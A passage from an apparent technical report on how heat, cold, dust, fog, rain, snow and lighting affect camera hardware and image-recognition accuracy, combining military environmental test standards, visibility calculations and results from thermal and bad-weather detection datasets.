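where α is the expansion coefficient of the lens material, n its refractive index and dn/dT the change in that index per °C. Many thermal cameras have lenses of germanium, for which n is about 4, dn/dT about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and α about 6 × 10⁻⁶. Warming a 100 mm germanium lens by 28 °C shortens its focal length by about 0.36 mm, while an aluminum housing grows by 0.06 mm, so the image ends up 0.42 mm from the sensor. A lens with an aperture of f/1 tolerates only about 0.02 mm. At −51 °C, which is 72 °C below room temperature, the error is about 1.1 mm in the other direction. Manufacturers know this and build in compensation, such as a motor or a second lens material, and a chamber test can show whether the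 compensation works over the whole range. Ordinary glass shifts far less.

A window fogs when its surface is colder than the dew point of the air touching it. In hot-dry air at 49 °C and 3 percent relative humidity, the dew point is about −7 °C, so no window in that test will fog. In the hot-humid cycle the dew point reaches 31 °C, and a camera that comes out of an air-conditioned vehicle at 24 °C will fog at once. The inside of the window will also fog on any cold day if a technician closed the case in a room at 21 °C and 50 percent relative humidity, because the trapped air has a dew point of about 10 °C. The Department of Defense lists condensation and freezing among the typical problems of cold, but the cold test will reveal a fogged window only if someone examines the picture while the camera is still cold.

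Uncooled thermal cameras are also sensitive to changes in their own temperature. Each pixel is a tiny plate that warms slightly when infrared light strikes it, and the camera measures the change in the plate's electrical resistance. A target 1 °C warmer than its background warms the plate by only about a hundredth of a degree or less, so small changes in the temperature of the camera's body can produce a signal as large as the target's. The body warms for some time after startup and again whenever the sun or an engine heats it, which creates a slowly changing pattern of light and dark across the picture. Most of these cameras correct the pattern by periodically closing a shutter and measuring it, which briefly interrupts the video. A recognizer trained only on images from fully warmed-up cameras may not have learned to ignore the pattern.

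The computer can slow down while every picture stays perfect. Processors reduce their speed, or throttle, when they approach a temperature limit. The chip's temperature is roughly

T_chip = T_air + r · P

where P is the power in watts and r is the temperature rise per watt. Take a chip that draws 20 watts at full speed, with r = 2.5 °C per watt and a limit of 95 °C. In 21 °C air it runs at 71 °C. In 49 °C air it would reach 99 °C, so it has to cut its power to 18.4 watts. In a truck cab that has soaked to 71 °C, it can use only 9.6 watts. If speed falls in proportion to power, a recognizer that processes 30 frames a second at room temperature manages 14 in the hot cab. It finds the same vehicles in each frame as before, but a truck moving at 20 meters a second now travels 1.4 meters between frames instead of 0.7, which makes it harder to track. Accuracy on stored images would not reveal this.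 To keep the chamber from giving too favorable a result, Method 501.7 normally limits the air speed near the item to 1.7 meters a second, since a stronger draft would cool it unrealistically.

### A chamber test with the scene held fixed

*Beyond Clear Skies* kept the scene the same and varied the weather; a chamber test of a recognizer could vary the temperature of the hardware instead. For a visible-light camera, the tester could put a screen outside the chamber, so that the chamber's temperature does not change its brightness, and point the camera at it through a heated window. A thermal camera would need warmed targets, because a screen does not reproduce a vehicle's heat pattern. The tester would show the same pictures at 21, 42 and 49 °C and at the cold temperatures in the profile, and record noise, sharpness, missed vehicles, false alarms, frames per second and time to the first usable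 result.

A tester can separate the camera's effect from the computer's by saving pictures the camera took at 21 °C and at 49 °C, then running both sets on the computer at each temperature. If misses increase only with the pictures taken at 49 °C, the camera is responsible. If the detections are the same but arrive late whenever the computer is hot, the cause is throttling, and better cooling will help more than new training images.

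The test also fits the time limits of a chamber. Under Method 501.7, a tester whose operational check takes longer than 15 minutes has to restore the item to the test temperature before continuing. Fifteen minutes is enough to show 900 scenes for one second each. If the system misses 45 vehicles at 49 °C that it found at room temperature, and finds 18 that it had missed, the net loss is 27 of 900, or 3 percentage points. The standard error is √(45 + 18)/900, or about 0.9 points. A single check can detect a drop of 3 points because the same scenes are shown at both temperatures.

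Standards bodies already have tests for the optical half of this. *Optics and optical instruments*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has a test of how much solar radiation affects an instrument's performance, including its optical performance. ISO's *Optics and photonics* (2015) has a corresponding test for blowing dust. In a window test from ASTM (2021), another standards organization, the tester measures how much light a sample transmits, blasts it with dust at a chosen speed and angle, and measures again. The result is the change in transmission and in haze, the share of light that the scratched surface scatters. These measurements are more useful to a recognizer's developers than a pass or fail, because the developers can apply the measured haze to their test images and see at what level the recognizer starts to miss vehicles. All of these tests cover only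 the optics, so the recognizer still needs its own test.

### From the laboratory to the field

The Department of Defense cautions in MIL-STD-810 that an item may pass in the laboratory and still fail in the field. One reason is aging. Method 501.7 applies to exposures of months, not years, and to heat spread evenly through the item. For long-term aging, the department refers testers to the natural environment. Another reason is that most methods apply only one or two stresses at a time. Method 520.5 combines temperature, humidity and altitude, but the department tells testers to use it in addition to the separate heat and cold tests, not instead of them.

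The processor in the example shows how separate tests can miss a combined failure. Suppose dust clogs the air filter and raises r from 2.5 to 3.5 °C per watt. In a dust test at room temperature, the chip reaches 21 + 3.5 × 20 = 91 °C, which is under its limit, and the computer runs at full speed. In a heat test with a clean filter, the chip loses 8 percent of its power. A truck in the desert meets dust and heat together, and with a clogged filter in 49 °C air, the chip can use only 13 watts, a loss of about a third.

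## Which conditions that change the image do the categories leave out?

Desert dust clogs a computer's filter and also hangs in the air between the camera and the truck to be recognized. A dust chamber test shows the effect on the filter, but calculating the effect on the image requires the dust concentration, the grain size and the distance to the truck. The climatic categories provide none of these, because their daily cycles cover little besides temperature, humidity and solar radiation. MIL-HDBK-310 has a broader section on the worldwide surface environment, with 22 climatic elements, a few of which affect the image.

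### The 22 elements

| Elements in the worldwide surface section | Bearing on an image |
|---|---|
| Rainfall rate; blowing snow; sand and dust | Direct: particles between the camera and the target |
| Snow load; ice accretion; freeze-thaw cycles | Indirect: they accompany changes in the look of the ground or the window, but the handbook gives only weights, thicknesses and numbers of days |
| High temperature; low temperature; high absolute humidity; low absolute humidity; high temperature with high humidity; high relative humidity with high temperature; high relative humidity with low temperature; low relative humidity with high temperature; low relative humidity with low temperature | Mostly through the hardware; temperature also affects what a thermal camera sees |
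| Wind speed; hail size | Slight or brief: a swaying mast, moving branches, a few minutes of hail |
| High atmospheric pressure; low atmospheric pressure; high air density; low air density; ozone concentration | None worth testing |

The categories leave out fog, visibility, cloud, illumination, sun angle, ground cover and vegetation. The Department of Defense mentions some of these in passing. It recommends planning for 20 freeze-thaw days in the worst month in places such as central Germany, and it notes that fog accompanies those days but doesn't say how thick the fog is. It treats snow on the ground as a load, requiring a tent to bear 49 kg per square meter, the weight of a 51 cm fall in one day, but a recognizer's developers need to know whether the ground is white.

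Solar radiation is the closest measure of illumination in the daily cycles, but the Department of Defense includes it for its heating effect. Direct sunlight gives roughly 100,000 lux, a full moon about 0.2 lux and starlight about 0.001 lux. The tables list zero solar radiation for both moonlit and starlit nights, although a low-light camera may find a truck under a full moon and miss it under starlight.

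Other compilers of climatic data did include such factors. The U.S. Army Materiel Command's *Basic Environmental Concepts* (1974) lists fog and terrain as separate factors among its 21 environmental factors, with terrain covering soils, vegetation and topography. NASA's *Terrestrial Environment (Climatic) Criteria Handbook for Use in Aerospace Vehicle Development* has one chapter on precipitation, fog and icing and another on cloud phenomena and models of cloud cover. *A New Handbook for the Development of Space Vehicle Terrestrial Environment Design* (Johnson and Vaughan, 2008) lists mission analysis among the uses of a newer NASA edition, and cloud can matter to a mission without harming the vehicle. MIL-HDBK-310 is for equipment design, and an overcast sky does not damage equipment such as a gearbox. A commercial standards catalog still lists the 1997 edition of MIL-HDBK-310 as active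 and most current, so no later edition seems to have added the missing factors.

### How distance removes contrast

The contrast of a truck is the difference between its brightness and the background's, divided by the background's. In hazy air, particles scatter some of the truck's light out of the line of sight and scatter daylight into it. If L_t is the truck's brightness close up, L_h the brightness of the sky at the horizon and σ the extinction coefficient (the rate at which light is lost per kilometer), the truck at range R has the brightness

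L(R) = L_t · exp(−σR) + L_h · (1 − exp(−σR))

The horizon sky behind it keeps the brightness L_h. Subtracting L_h and dividing by it gives C = C₀ · exp(−σR), where C₀ is the contrast close up. By convention, visibility V is the distance at which a black object's contrast has dropped to 2 percent, about the least that a person can notice. Since ln(1/0.02) = 3.912, σ equals 3.912/V, and

C = C₀ · exp(−3.912 R/V)

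| Visibility | Contrast left at 200 m | Contrast left at 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 92% | 68% |
| 2 km | 68% | 14% |
| 1 km | 46% | 2% |
| 500 m | 21% | 0.04% |

The Army Materiel Command calls it fog only when visibility is 1 km or less, so the bottom two rows represent the edge of fog and a moderate fog. An ordinary camera records brightness in 256 steps. A black truck that is 200 steps darker than the sky close up is 135 steps darker at 1 km when visibility is 10 km. When visibility is 500 m, it is only 0.08 steps darker at that distance, which is less than the camera can record, so the truck does not appear in the picture. In that fog, training on more foggy images can help at 200 m, where a fifth of the contrast remains, but not at 1 km.

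Trucks usually stand in front of ground instead of sky. The difference in brightness between truck and ground still shrinks by exp(−σR), but the scattered daylight also brightens the ground, so the contrast becomes

C = C₀ / [1 + (L_h/L_b) · (exp(σR) − 1)]

where L_b is the brightness of the ground close up. Fresh snow under an overcast sky is about as bright as the horizon, which brings back the simpler formula and 68 percent at 1 km with 10 km of visibility. If the horizon is five times as bright as a dark forest behind the truck, only 29 percent is left. A test record therefore needs the ground cover as well as the visibility, even for such a simple measure as contrast.

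### Visibility from the handbook's rain, snow and dust

The handbook has no visibility figures for rain, but an engineer can calculate them from its drop counts. A drop much larger than the wavelength of light removes about twice the light that falls on its cross-section, half by blocking or redirecting it and half by diffraction. For n drops of diameter d in each cubic meter,

σ = 2 · Σ n · πd²/4

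The Department of Defense estimates that at 0.6 mm a minute, the starting value for rain, a cubic meter of air holds 1,154 drops about 1 mm in diameter, 260 of 2 mm, 26 of 3 mm and 2 of 4 mm. Multiplying each count by the diameter squared and adding the results gives 1,154 + 1,040 + 234 + 32 = 2,460 square millimeters. Multiplying that by π/2 gives 3,864 square millimeters per cubic meter, which corresponds to an extinction of 3.9 per kilometer and a visibility of 1.0 km.

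The handbook also gives the water content of this rain as 1.6 grams per cubic meter, but the drops just counted would hold 2.1 grams. This is probably because each size band contains more small drops than large ones, so its midpoint overstates the typical drop size. Shrinking all the drops until they hold 1.6 grams lowers the extinction to 3.2 per kilometer. A standard formula for drop sizes, published by J. S. Marshall and W. M. Palmer in 1948, gives 3.5.

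| Rain rate | Frequency in the worst month | Extinction from drop counts (per km) | Adjusted to the water content | Marshall-Palmer formula | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 mm a minute | 0.5% | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 to 1.2 km |
| 1.4 mm a minute | 0.1% | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 0.55 to 0.66 km |
| 2.8 mm a minute | 0.01% | 11.8 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 0.33 to 0.43 km |

The three estimates agree fairly well, considering that the Department of Defense based its counts on tropical cyclones and Marshall and Palmer measured rain in Canada. The counts leave out drops smaller than 0.5 mm, which by the Marshall-Palmer formula would add about 8 percent to the extinction at the lowest rate. Diffraction causes a larger error in the other direction. Raindrops diffract light by less than a tenth of a degree, and a wide-angle camera still collects most of that light. Its loss may be only a little over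 half the calculated loss, which would put the visibility at 0.6 mm a minute closer to 2 km. The figures are accurate enough to choose a range of test conditions but not to predict a miss rate.

For fog, snow and dust, the available data are the mass of particles in the air, M, and their size. Since a particle's mass grows with d³ and its cross-section with d², the same rule becomes

σ = 3M / (ρd)

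where ρ is the density of the particle's material. Small particles therefore hide much more per gram. The U.S. Army Materiel Command puts the water in fog at 0.01 to 1.0 grams per cubic meter, with the largest droplets usually near 20 micrometers across. A fog with 0.1 grams in droplets of that size has an extinction of 15 per kilometer and a visibility of 260 m. It contains a sixteenth of the water in the rain above and hides the truck more than four times as strongly. Real droplets are mostly smaller, so the visibility would be lower still.

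A Department of Defense handbook gives the mass of blowing snow that crosses each square meter every second at several heights, in the 25-knot wind that central Canada has for 1 percent of January. The handbook also has a formula for the wind speed at each height, and dividing the flow by that speed gives the mass of snow in each cubic meter of air. The grain sizes in the handbook's table average about 100 micrometers when weighted for this purpose.

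| Height above the snow | Snow flow (grams per m² per second) | Snow in the air (grams per m³) | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 16 | 1.4 | 90 m |
| 2.5 m | 6.9 | 0.55 | 220 m |
| 5 m | 4.0 | 0.30 | 410 m |
| 10 m | 2.2 | 0.15 | 790 m |

The calculation assumes that the grains move as fast as the wind and have the same sizes at every height. They actually get slightly smaller higher up, so the lower rows are probably too favorable. Still, in the same storm, a camera at 10 m can see roughly nine times as far along a level line as one at 1 m. It gains less when it looks down at a truck, because the last part of the view passes through the thickest snow. A test report that states only "blowing snow, −25 °C" leaves out the camera's height, which may decide the result.

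Dust concentration is harder to convert to visibility because the result depends on grain size. The Department of Defense gives concentrations of 0.177 grams per cubic meter for natural conditions, 1.06 near moving vehicles and 2.19 near helicopters over loose ground. For grain size it gives only an upper limit, stating that most natural dust is smaller than 150 micrometers. At the natural concentration, quartz grains averaging 20 micrometers allow a visibility of about 390 m, and quartz grains averaging 100 micrometers allow about 2 km. A program concerned with dust therefore has to measure the grain sizes at its test site.

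### Thermal contrast changes sign during the day

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, so a truck stands out only if it appears warmer or colder than what is behind it. Raindrops are much larger than both visible and infrared wavelengths, so heavy rain hides a truck from a thermal camera about as well as from an ordinary one. In clear air, whether the truck stands out depends mostly on how it and the ground heat up and cool down.

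The Department of Defense's margin of 15 to 30 °C for sunlit ground puts the surface at 64 to 79 °C when the air in the hot-dry cycle peaks. Thin sheet metal in the sun can easily reach a temperature within that span, and a parked truck may then have almost no thermal contrast. The metal also warms and cools faster than the soil. A simple model, with made-up but plausible values for an unused truck and t as the hour of the day, is

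T_truck = 50 + 20 · cos(15° · (t − 13))
T_ground = 52 + 18 · cos(15° · (t − 14))

in °C. The ground peaks at 70 °C at 2 p.m., near the middle of the handbook's range, and the truck peaks an hour earlier.

| Time | Truck minus ground |
|---|---|
| about 4:30 a.m. | 0 °C |
| 6 a.m. | +1.8 °C |
| 9 a.m. | +3.3 °C |
| about 1:30 p.m. | 0 °C |
| 4 p.m. | −3.4 °C |
| 9 p.m. | −7.3 °C |

In a thermal image, the truck is brighter than the ground in the morning and darker in the evening. It nearly disappears around 1:30 p.m. and 4:30 a.m. These times depend on the paint, the soil type, soil moisture, wind and cloud cover, and a running engine adds a hot spot that stays visible all day. But the contrast will usually reverse twice a day as long as metal responds to the sun faster than soil does. A recognizer trained on thermal images from the morning may therefore fail in the evening of the same day,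 in the same climatic category and perhaps at the same air temperature. In the hot-dry cycle, for example, the air passes 42 °C both in the late morning and at 8 p.m.

Severe cold may be easier for a thermal camera. Because the coldest air lies just above the snow, a parked truck at the temperature of the surrounding air should be slightly warmer than the snow. With little or no sun, this difference does not reverse during the day. However, the U.S. Army Cold Regions Test Center's *Cold Regions Environmental Considerations* (2009), an overview for people who test equipment in the cold, warns that snow, ice and frozen ground "dramatically alter" infrared signatures and greatly reduce the effectiveness of sensors. It gives no measurements of the loss, so the warning is only a reason to test.

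### Four scenes at −51 °C

The severe-cold category has one set of figures for −51 °C, but a dark green truck on open snow could look at least four different ways in images taken at that temperature.

Under a clear sky, the sun can be barely above the horizon. At noon in mid-January, in the part of Siberia that sets the world's low temperatures, the sun is about 7 degrees high at the southern edge and less than 1 degree at the northern edge. At 7 degrees, a truck 2.5 m tall casts a shadow about 21 m long. The U.S. Army Materiel Command describes an olive or dark green vehicle on snow as essentially black to the eye, which makes this the easiest of the four scenes. It also notes that a dark object is easier to see when the sun is behind it, because its shadow darkens the snow in front of it.

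Clear air over snow can also distort an image, because light bends as it passes between the cold air at the surface and the warmer air above. The U.S. Army Cold Regions Test Center describes looming, in which objects appear much closer and higher than they are. Shimmer can be worse over snow than over any other surface, according to the Army Materiel Command. It increases as the wind rises to about 8 km an hour and decreases in stronger wind. Recognition over snow could therefore depend on differences in wind that testers may not consider relevant to a cold test.

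During the polar night, an ordinary camera has only moonlight, starlight or artificial light, even if the truck, the snow and the temperature are the same as in daylight. The Cold Regions Test Center reports that people can see exceptionally well over open snow on a clear, calm, moonlit night, but that a snow-covered forest becomes extremely dark. A test team could therefore get opposite results on the same night by moving the truck from a clearing into the trees.

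Ice fog consists of tiny airborne ice crystals. It forms naturally at about −40 °C, and at milder sub-zero temperatures when there is enough water vapor and fine dust, both of which vehicles and people supply. The Cold Regions Test Center reports that ice fog forms around convoys, animal herds and recently fired guns. In the Army Materiel Command's example from Fairbanks, Alaska, heating plants, power-station cooling ponds and car exhausts put 600 kg of water into the air every minute and sustained a dense fog at about −40 °C. Exhaust from the truck or from the vehicle carrying the camera could hide the truck from the camera. A tester who switches off all engines for safety and quiet would remove the condition that most needs testing.

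How much ice fog reduces visibility is uncertain. The Army Materiel Command says that visibility may drop to 3 m. By the formula for particles in air, that would take about 4 grams of ice per cubic meter in 10-micrometer crystals, which is four times the highest water content the Command reports for any fog. If the 3 m figure is correct, it probably applies only right beside a source of vapor. The two Army sources also disagree on crystal size. The Materiel Command gives average diameters of 2 to 20 micrometers, and the Cold Regions Test Center gives a range of 20 to 100. For the same mass of ice, visibility through 10-micrometer crystals is a sixth of that through 60-micrometer crystals, so a planner should measure visibility at the site instead of calculating it from either source's crystal sizes.

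The fourth scene is a whiteout, which happens when an overcast sky and a snow-covered surface are equally bright. Shadows and the horizon disappear, people lose their sense of depth and, in the Cold Regions Test Center's words, "Only dark objects can be seen." A dark green truck should still be visible. The Army Materiel Command says that a whiteout under cloud does not materially shorten the distance at which a person can see a dark object. But tire tracks and drifts disappear along with the shadows, so a recognizer can't use them to judge size or position. A truck in white paint may disappear too. Colored markings do not help, because colors turn gray with distance well before the object fades out.

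What a whiteout test covers depends partly on the test team's definition of whiteout. In one chapter, the Army Materiel Command attributes whiteout to snow cover combined with fog, which hides dark trucks. In another, low cloud above clear air is enough. A report of "good detection in whiteout" could describe either condition.

A whiteout under cloud is unlikely at −51 °C because the lowest temperatures need clear skies. The Army Materiel Command says that whiteouts with the cloud base above the surface are most frequent in the warm months. A test team in Alaska that waits for the coldest weather will therefore tend to miss these whiteouts. A battery that passes at −51 °C largely doesn't need a test at −10 °C, but a recognizer may face a harder scene at −10 °C that the colder test could not have included.

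### One gravel road in two categories

The categories can also separate conditions that look the same. A truck parked on a gravel road under an even gray sky in July, at an air temperature of 15 °C, could be in interior Alaska, most of which belongs to the cold category, or in Minnesota, in the basic category. The U.S. Army Cold Regions Test Center gives a mean maximum of about 20 °C for the warmest month in the subarctic, so 15 °C is an ordinary summer temperature there. Because the truck, gravel and light are the same, a recognizer would have no way to tell the places apart.

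The mismatch arises because a place's worst month determines its category. If a program sorts its test images by location, the two sets count as coverage of two categories, though the second set adds almost nothing. If it sorts them by the temperature on the day, both sets fall within the range of the basic category, and a summer at an Alaskan test site adds no cold coverage. Sorting by temperature is more accurate, but neither method records that the surface was gravel and the sky was overcast.

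Places with similar cold spells can look very different. The Cold Regions Test Center compares the subarctic, which has open woodland and forests of thin spruce and pine, with milder regions that can have similar winter extremes. Of these, the continental regions have larger trees of many kinds, and the dry steppes have short grass, shrubs or bare ground. Snow cover also differs. In the Army Materiel Command's intermediate cold zone, which corresponds roughly to the cold part of the basic category, 102 to 152 cm of snow may fall in a season, but frequent thaws can limit the greatest depth on the ground to 30–46 cm. In the coldest zone, nothing melts for four to eight months. A field in the intermediate zone can therefore go from white to brown and back several times in a winter, and a camera there needs to work on snow, bare ground and patchy snow. The Army added terrain factors to AR 70-38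 in 2020, which may help account for vegetation but not for thaws.

The gravel example needs an overcast sky because on a clear day the two pictures would differ. At noon in mid-July the sun is about 47 degrees high at 64 degrees north, in interior Alaska, and about 66 degrees high at 45 degrees north, in Minnesota. The truck's shadow is therefore 2.3 m long in Alaska and 1.1 m in Minnesota. This difference comes from latitude, date and time of day, not temperature, and any camera with a clock and a satellite positioning receiver can store all three with each picture.

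## Does measured recognition accuracy follow climate or the scene?

Few image collections store the weather with each picture, but one from a thermal camera above the harbor front in Aalborg, Denmark, does. In *Seasons in Drift* (2021), Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues matched eight months of its video with readings from the Danish weather service, which let them compare a recognizer's accuracy with air temperature, humidity, wind, rain and time of day. Other researchers varied the visibility, the light or the background. None of them set out to separate climate from scene, but some of their comparisons hold one nearly constant while the other changes.

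### January to August at one harbor

The camera records infrared radiation as grayscale images of 384 by 288 pixels. Nikolov and colleagues kept two minutes of video from every half hour, 298 hours in all. They trained two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, to find people, using 100 images from February, the coldest month, and tested them on 100 images each from January, April and August. YOLOv5 finds all objects in a single pass over the image, while Faster R-CNN first picks out regions likely to contain objects and then classifies them.

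The researchers scored both by average precision. A reported box counts as correct if its overlap with a hand-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover together. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of people that the detector finds. Reporting more doubtful boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision, so average precision averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1.

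| Test month | Average air temperature | Average humidity | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | −0.5 °C | 90% | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| April | 4.5 °C | 97% | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| August | 16.9 °C | 79% | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Both detectors lost much of their accuracy between January and April, although the average temperature rose by only 5 °C. From April to August the temperature rose by another 12 °C, but YOLOv5 lost almost no more accuracy and Faster R-CNN recovered slightly. If warmth itself were the cause, the larger rise should have reduced accuracy more. With only 100 pictures a month, accuracy differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance, but the drop from January to April is probably too large for that.

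All of these temperatures lie well inside the Army's basic category. A program that tested YOLOv5 in January could have marked that category as covered, but in April, with the same camera at the same quay, the score was 39 percent lower.

Nikolov and colleagues also compared accuracy with the weather picture by picture. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Its correlation with air temperature was 0.26 for YOLOv5 and 0.35 for Faster R-CNN. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, so temperature accounts for 7 percent of the variation in YOLOv5's accuracy and 13 percent in Faster R-CNN's. Humidity accounts for 7 and 21 percent, respectively. Wind speed and rain had no significant correlation with either detector's accuracy.

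The correlations were much stronger for an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and rebuild them. It rebuilds pictures badly when they differ from those in its training set, so its error is a rough measure of distribution shift. For the simplest autoencoder in the study, this error had a correlation of 0.68 with temperature, which means temperature accounted for 46 percent of the variation in the error. Air temperature therefore predicted fairly well how unfamiliar a picture looked, but it was a poor guide to whether a detector found the people in it.

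The researchers then applied Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help to predict another. They ran three versions of the test on each detector. Temperature helped to predict accuracy in one of the six cases, humidity in three, the change between day and night in three, and the level of scene activity in none. Nikolov and colleagues recommend that people building similar data sets prioritize covering temperature, humidity, day and night, and scene activity. Their autoencoder results support including temperature more strongly than their detector results do.

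A retraining experiment gives another reason to doubt that accuracy follows climate. The team found that the pictures and weather began to differ clearly from February's on March 5, and added 100 pictures from the following week to the training set. YOLOv5's score rose from 0.49 to 0.66 in April and from 0.48 to 0.61 in August. March averaged about 4 °C, so pictures from cool weather improved detection in August, at 17 °C. The January score also rose, from 0.79 to 0.87, so part of the gain came from doubling the number of training pictures. But the gains in the later months were larger, even though the training set included no warm-weather pictures.

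### Temperature or sunlight?

*ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) reports a competition on a larger version of the Danish data, with 1,689 clips from 188 days and boxes around people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles. Competitors trained models on clips from February, and the organizers tested them on the other months. The score was stricter than before because it averages over ten overlap requirements between 50 and 95 percent. The table lists the results for training on all of February beside weather averages from the original data set, which fit the competition's clips only approximately.

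| Test month | Air temperature | Solar radiation (W/m²) | Organizers' YOLOv5 | Winning team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | −0.5 °C | 24 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| March | 3.8 °C | 99 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| April | 4.5 °C | 67 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| May | 10.7 °C | 257 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| June | 16.4 °C | 256 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| July | 12.9 °C | 270 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| August | 16.9 °C | 198 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| September | not given | not given | 0.18 | 0.48 |

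Over the seven months with weather averages, detection scores fell as temperature rose, with a correlation of −0.82 for the organizers' detector and −0.85 for the winner's. The correlations with solar radiation were slightly stronger, at −0.89 and −0.92. Both detectors scored lowest in July, which had the most sun but was cooler than June and August. Seven months are too few to choose between temperature and sunlight as the explanation. The 2021 correlations cannot settle it either, because Nikolov and colleagues left out any weather reading that was closely correlated with others, and they did not keep sunlight.

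Neither temperature nor sunlight explains the drop in April, when the organizers' detector scored 28 percent lower than in March, although April was about as warm and had less sun. April was the wettest month in the data, with an average humidity of 97 percent, so rain or wet ground may have changed how the scene appeared. However, Johansen and colleagues found that accuracy generally rises with humidity. They suggest that humid days tend to be cloudy, and that clouds make the scene more uniform than a partly sunny sky does.

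The winning team scored 0.48 in September, its best result of the year, although September in Denmark is much warmer than March. If September averaged 14 °C, a typical value, including it weakens the correlation between the winner's score and temperature from −0.85 to −0.37, while the correlation for the organizers' detector stays at −0.82. A single month should not carry much weight, and the September clips may have been few or easy. If the result is sound, though, some of the apparent effect of temperature came from a weakness of the older detector that better methods removed. The winners combined larger detectors and used neighboring frames to strengthen uncertain detections.

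Much of the link with temperature probably comes from how the camera assigns gray levels. In *Meta-token Learning for Thermal Object Detection with Transformers*, Parola, Johansen and colleagues explain that the camera measures relative temperatures and periodically recalibrates itself to increase the contrast in the scene. A face at 30 °C is white if everything else in view is colder, but medium gray if the water is at 15 °C and a sunlit quay is at 45 °C. In the images in *Seasons in Drift*, people are lighter than the background in some seasons and darker in others. For a detector trained in February, then, a weather station's air temperature is mostly a proxy for how warm the quay is compared with the people on it.

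Johansen and colleagues point out that people also dress and behave differently with the season, and a thick coat hides much of the body's heat from the camera, but the data have no labels for clothing. Crowding seems to matter less, since the leading teams' accuracy changed little as pictures became more crowded. Some of the summer drop in accuracy could also come from the camera warming up, but the weather readings do not include the temperature of its housing.

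Results from two groups are consistent with the view that the useful information is in the picture and that weather readings repeat part of it, though the groups did not test their methods against each other. In earlier work, Parola's group made a detector predict the weather from the picture as a side task, and detection did not improve. They then gave a detector recent weather readings as an additional input. The best version improved detection, but they conclude that the model exploited the readings only "partially". *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection via Appearance-Guided Mixture of Experts* (Aakerberg, Nasrollahi and Moeslund, 2026) describes a detector built from several specialized parts, which uses the look of the picture to decide which parts to use. It had the highest peak accuracy in their comparison and ranked more consistently from month to month than larger single models.

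Newer detectors still have this problem. In *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge*, Johansen, Parola and colleagues (2026) describe another competition they ran on the Danish data. They analyzed the entries from 14 teams and still found failures that depended on the month.

A study of landmine detection shows a seasonal effect of similar size with a different target. In *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025), a drone photographed mines with a visible-light and a thermal camera in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, in both January and May. Average precision over all mine types and detectors was 47 to 51 percent in January and 29 to 36 percent in May, depending on the time of day. The months differed by about 15 points on average, more than the times of day differed within either month. For plastic anti-tank mines at noon, the score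 was 76 percent in January and 51 percent in May. Detection was more accurate in the colder month, the opposite of what a tester would assume from the way climate strains equipment. January and May differ in sunlight, soil moisture and probably plant growth as well as temperature, and two dates are not enough to tell which of these mattered.

### Fog, night, rain and snow

Visibility and light can change greatly with little change in air temperature. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove through Switzerland with a windshield camera and collected 4,006 images, about 1,000 each in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. They kept only stretches where the condition was intense, and each recording had only one of the four conditions.

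The task is segmentation, in which the model assigns every pixel to one of 19 classes such as road, car or person. The score for each class is the number of pixels the model labels correctly divided by the number that either the model or the human annotators put in that class. The table gives the average over the classes, called the mean intersection over union, in percent for one network, DeepLabv3+. The first column of scores is for the network after training on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in clear daylight, and each of the other columns is for the network after training on 400 pictures of one condition.

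| Test pictures | Trained in clear daylight | Trained in fog | Trained at night | Trained in rain | Trained in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 65.2 | 59.2 |
| Night | 25.0 | 40.7 | 59.2 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 63.5 | 55.6 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 63.5 | 70.5 |

Night was the hardest condition for every network that Sakaridis and colleagues tested, and night occurs in all four climatic categories. The network trained on snow scored only 38.0 at night, so a field test in snow would not have predicted how hard night was. The network trained at night did better in the other conditions than the networks trained in those conditions did at night.

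A network trained on rain pictures scored 63.5 in snow, compared with 42.0 after training in clear daylight and 70.5 after training in snow. Training on rain thus closed three quarters of the gap without any snow pictures. Rain and snow may look alike in some ways, such as gray skies and dull colors. However, the rain and snow pictures also come from the same camera in the same country, and the clear-daylight pictures do not. The gap between training in clear daylight and training in snow therefore overstates the effect of weather. The team photographed the same Swiss streets in clear weather but did not label those pictures for scoring, so the share of the gap due to the camera and the place is unknown.

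The averages also hide errors that would matter to a user. The network trained and tested at night scored 85.0 on cars but 8.3 on trucks, while the network trained and tested in snow scored 61.7 on trucks. The likely cause of the low night score is that few of the 400 night pictures showed trucks, since darkness does not make trucks ten times harder to see than cars. The score for people was 53.5 in fog and 78.2 in snow. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute the weak results in fog to the loss of contrast combined with the small size of distant people.

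Clear-weather results were a poor guide to which network to choose. HRNet scored highest of the four networks compared, at 75.0, when trained on all four conditions. When trained only on clear daylight, it scored 35.3 on the same pictures, below the 43.7 of RefineNet, an older network. These results are from 2021, and newer networks probably score higher throughout.

This study used no weather readings, so it can't show how much temperature adds to the effect of the scene. Lenhard and colleagues' drone experiment, described earlier, suggests that it may add little, because detectors missed many more drones in computer-generated snow, which had no temperature.

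### New places in the same region

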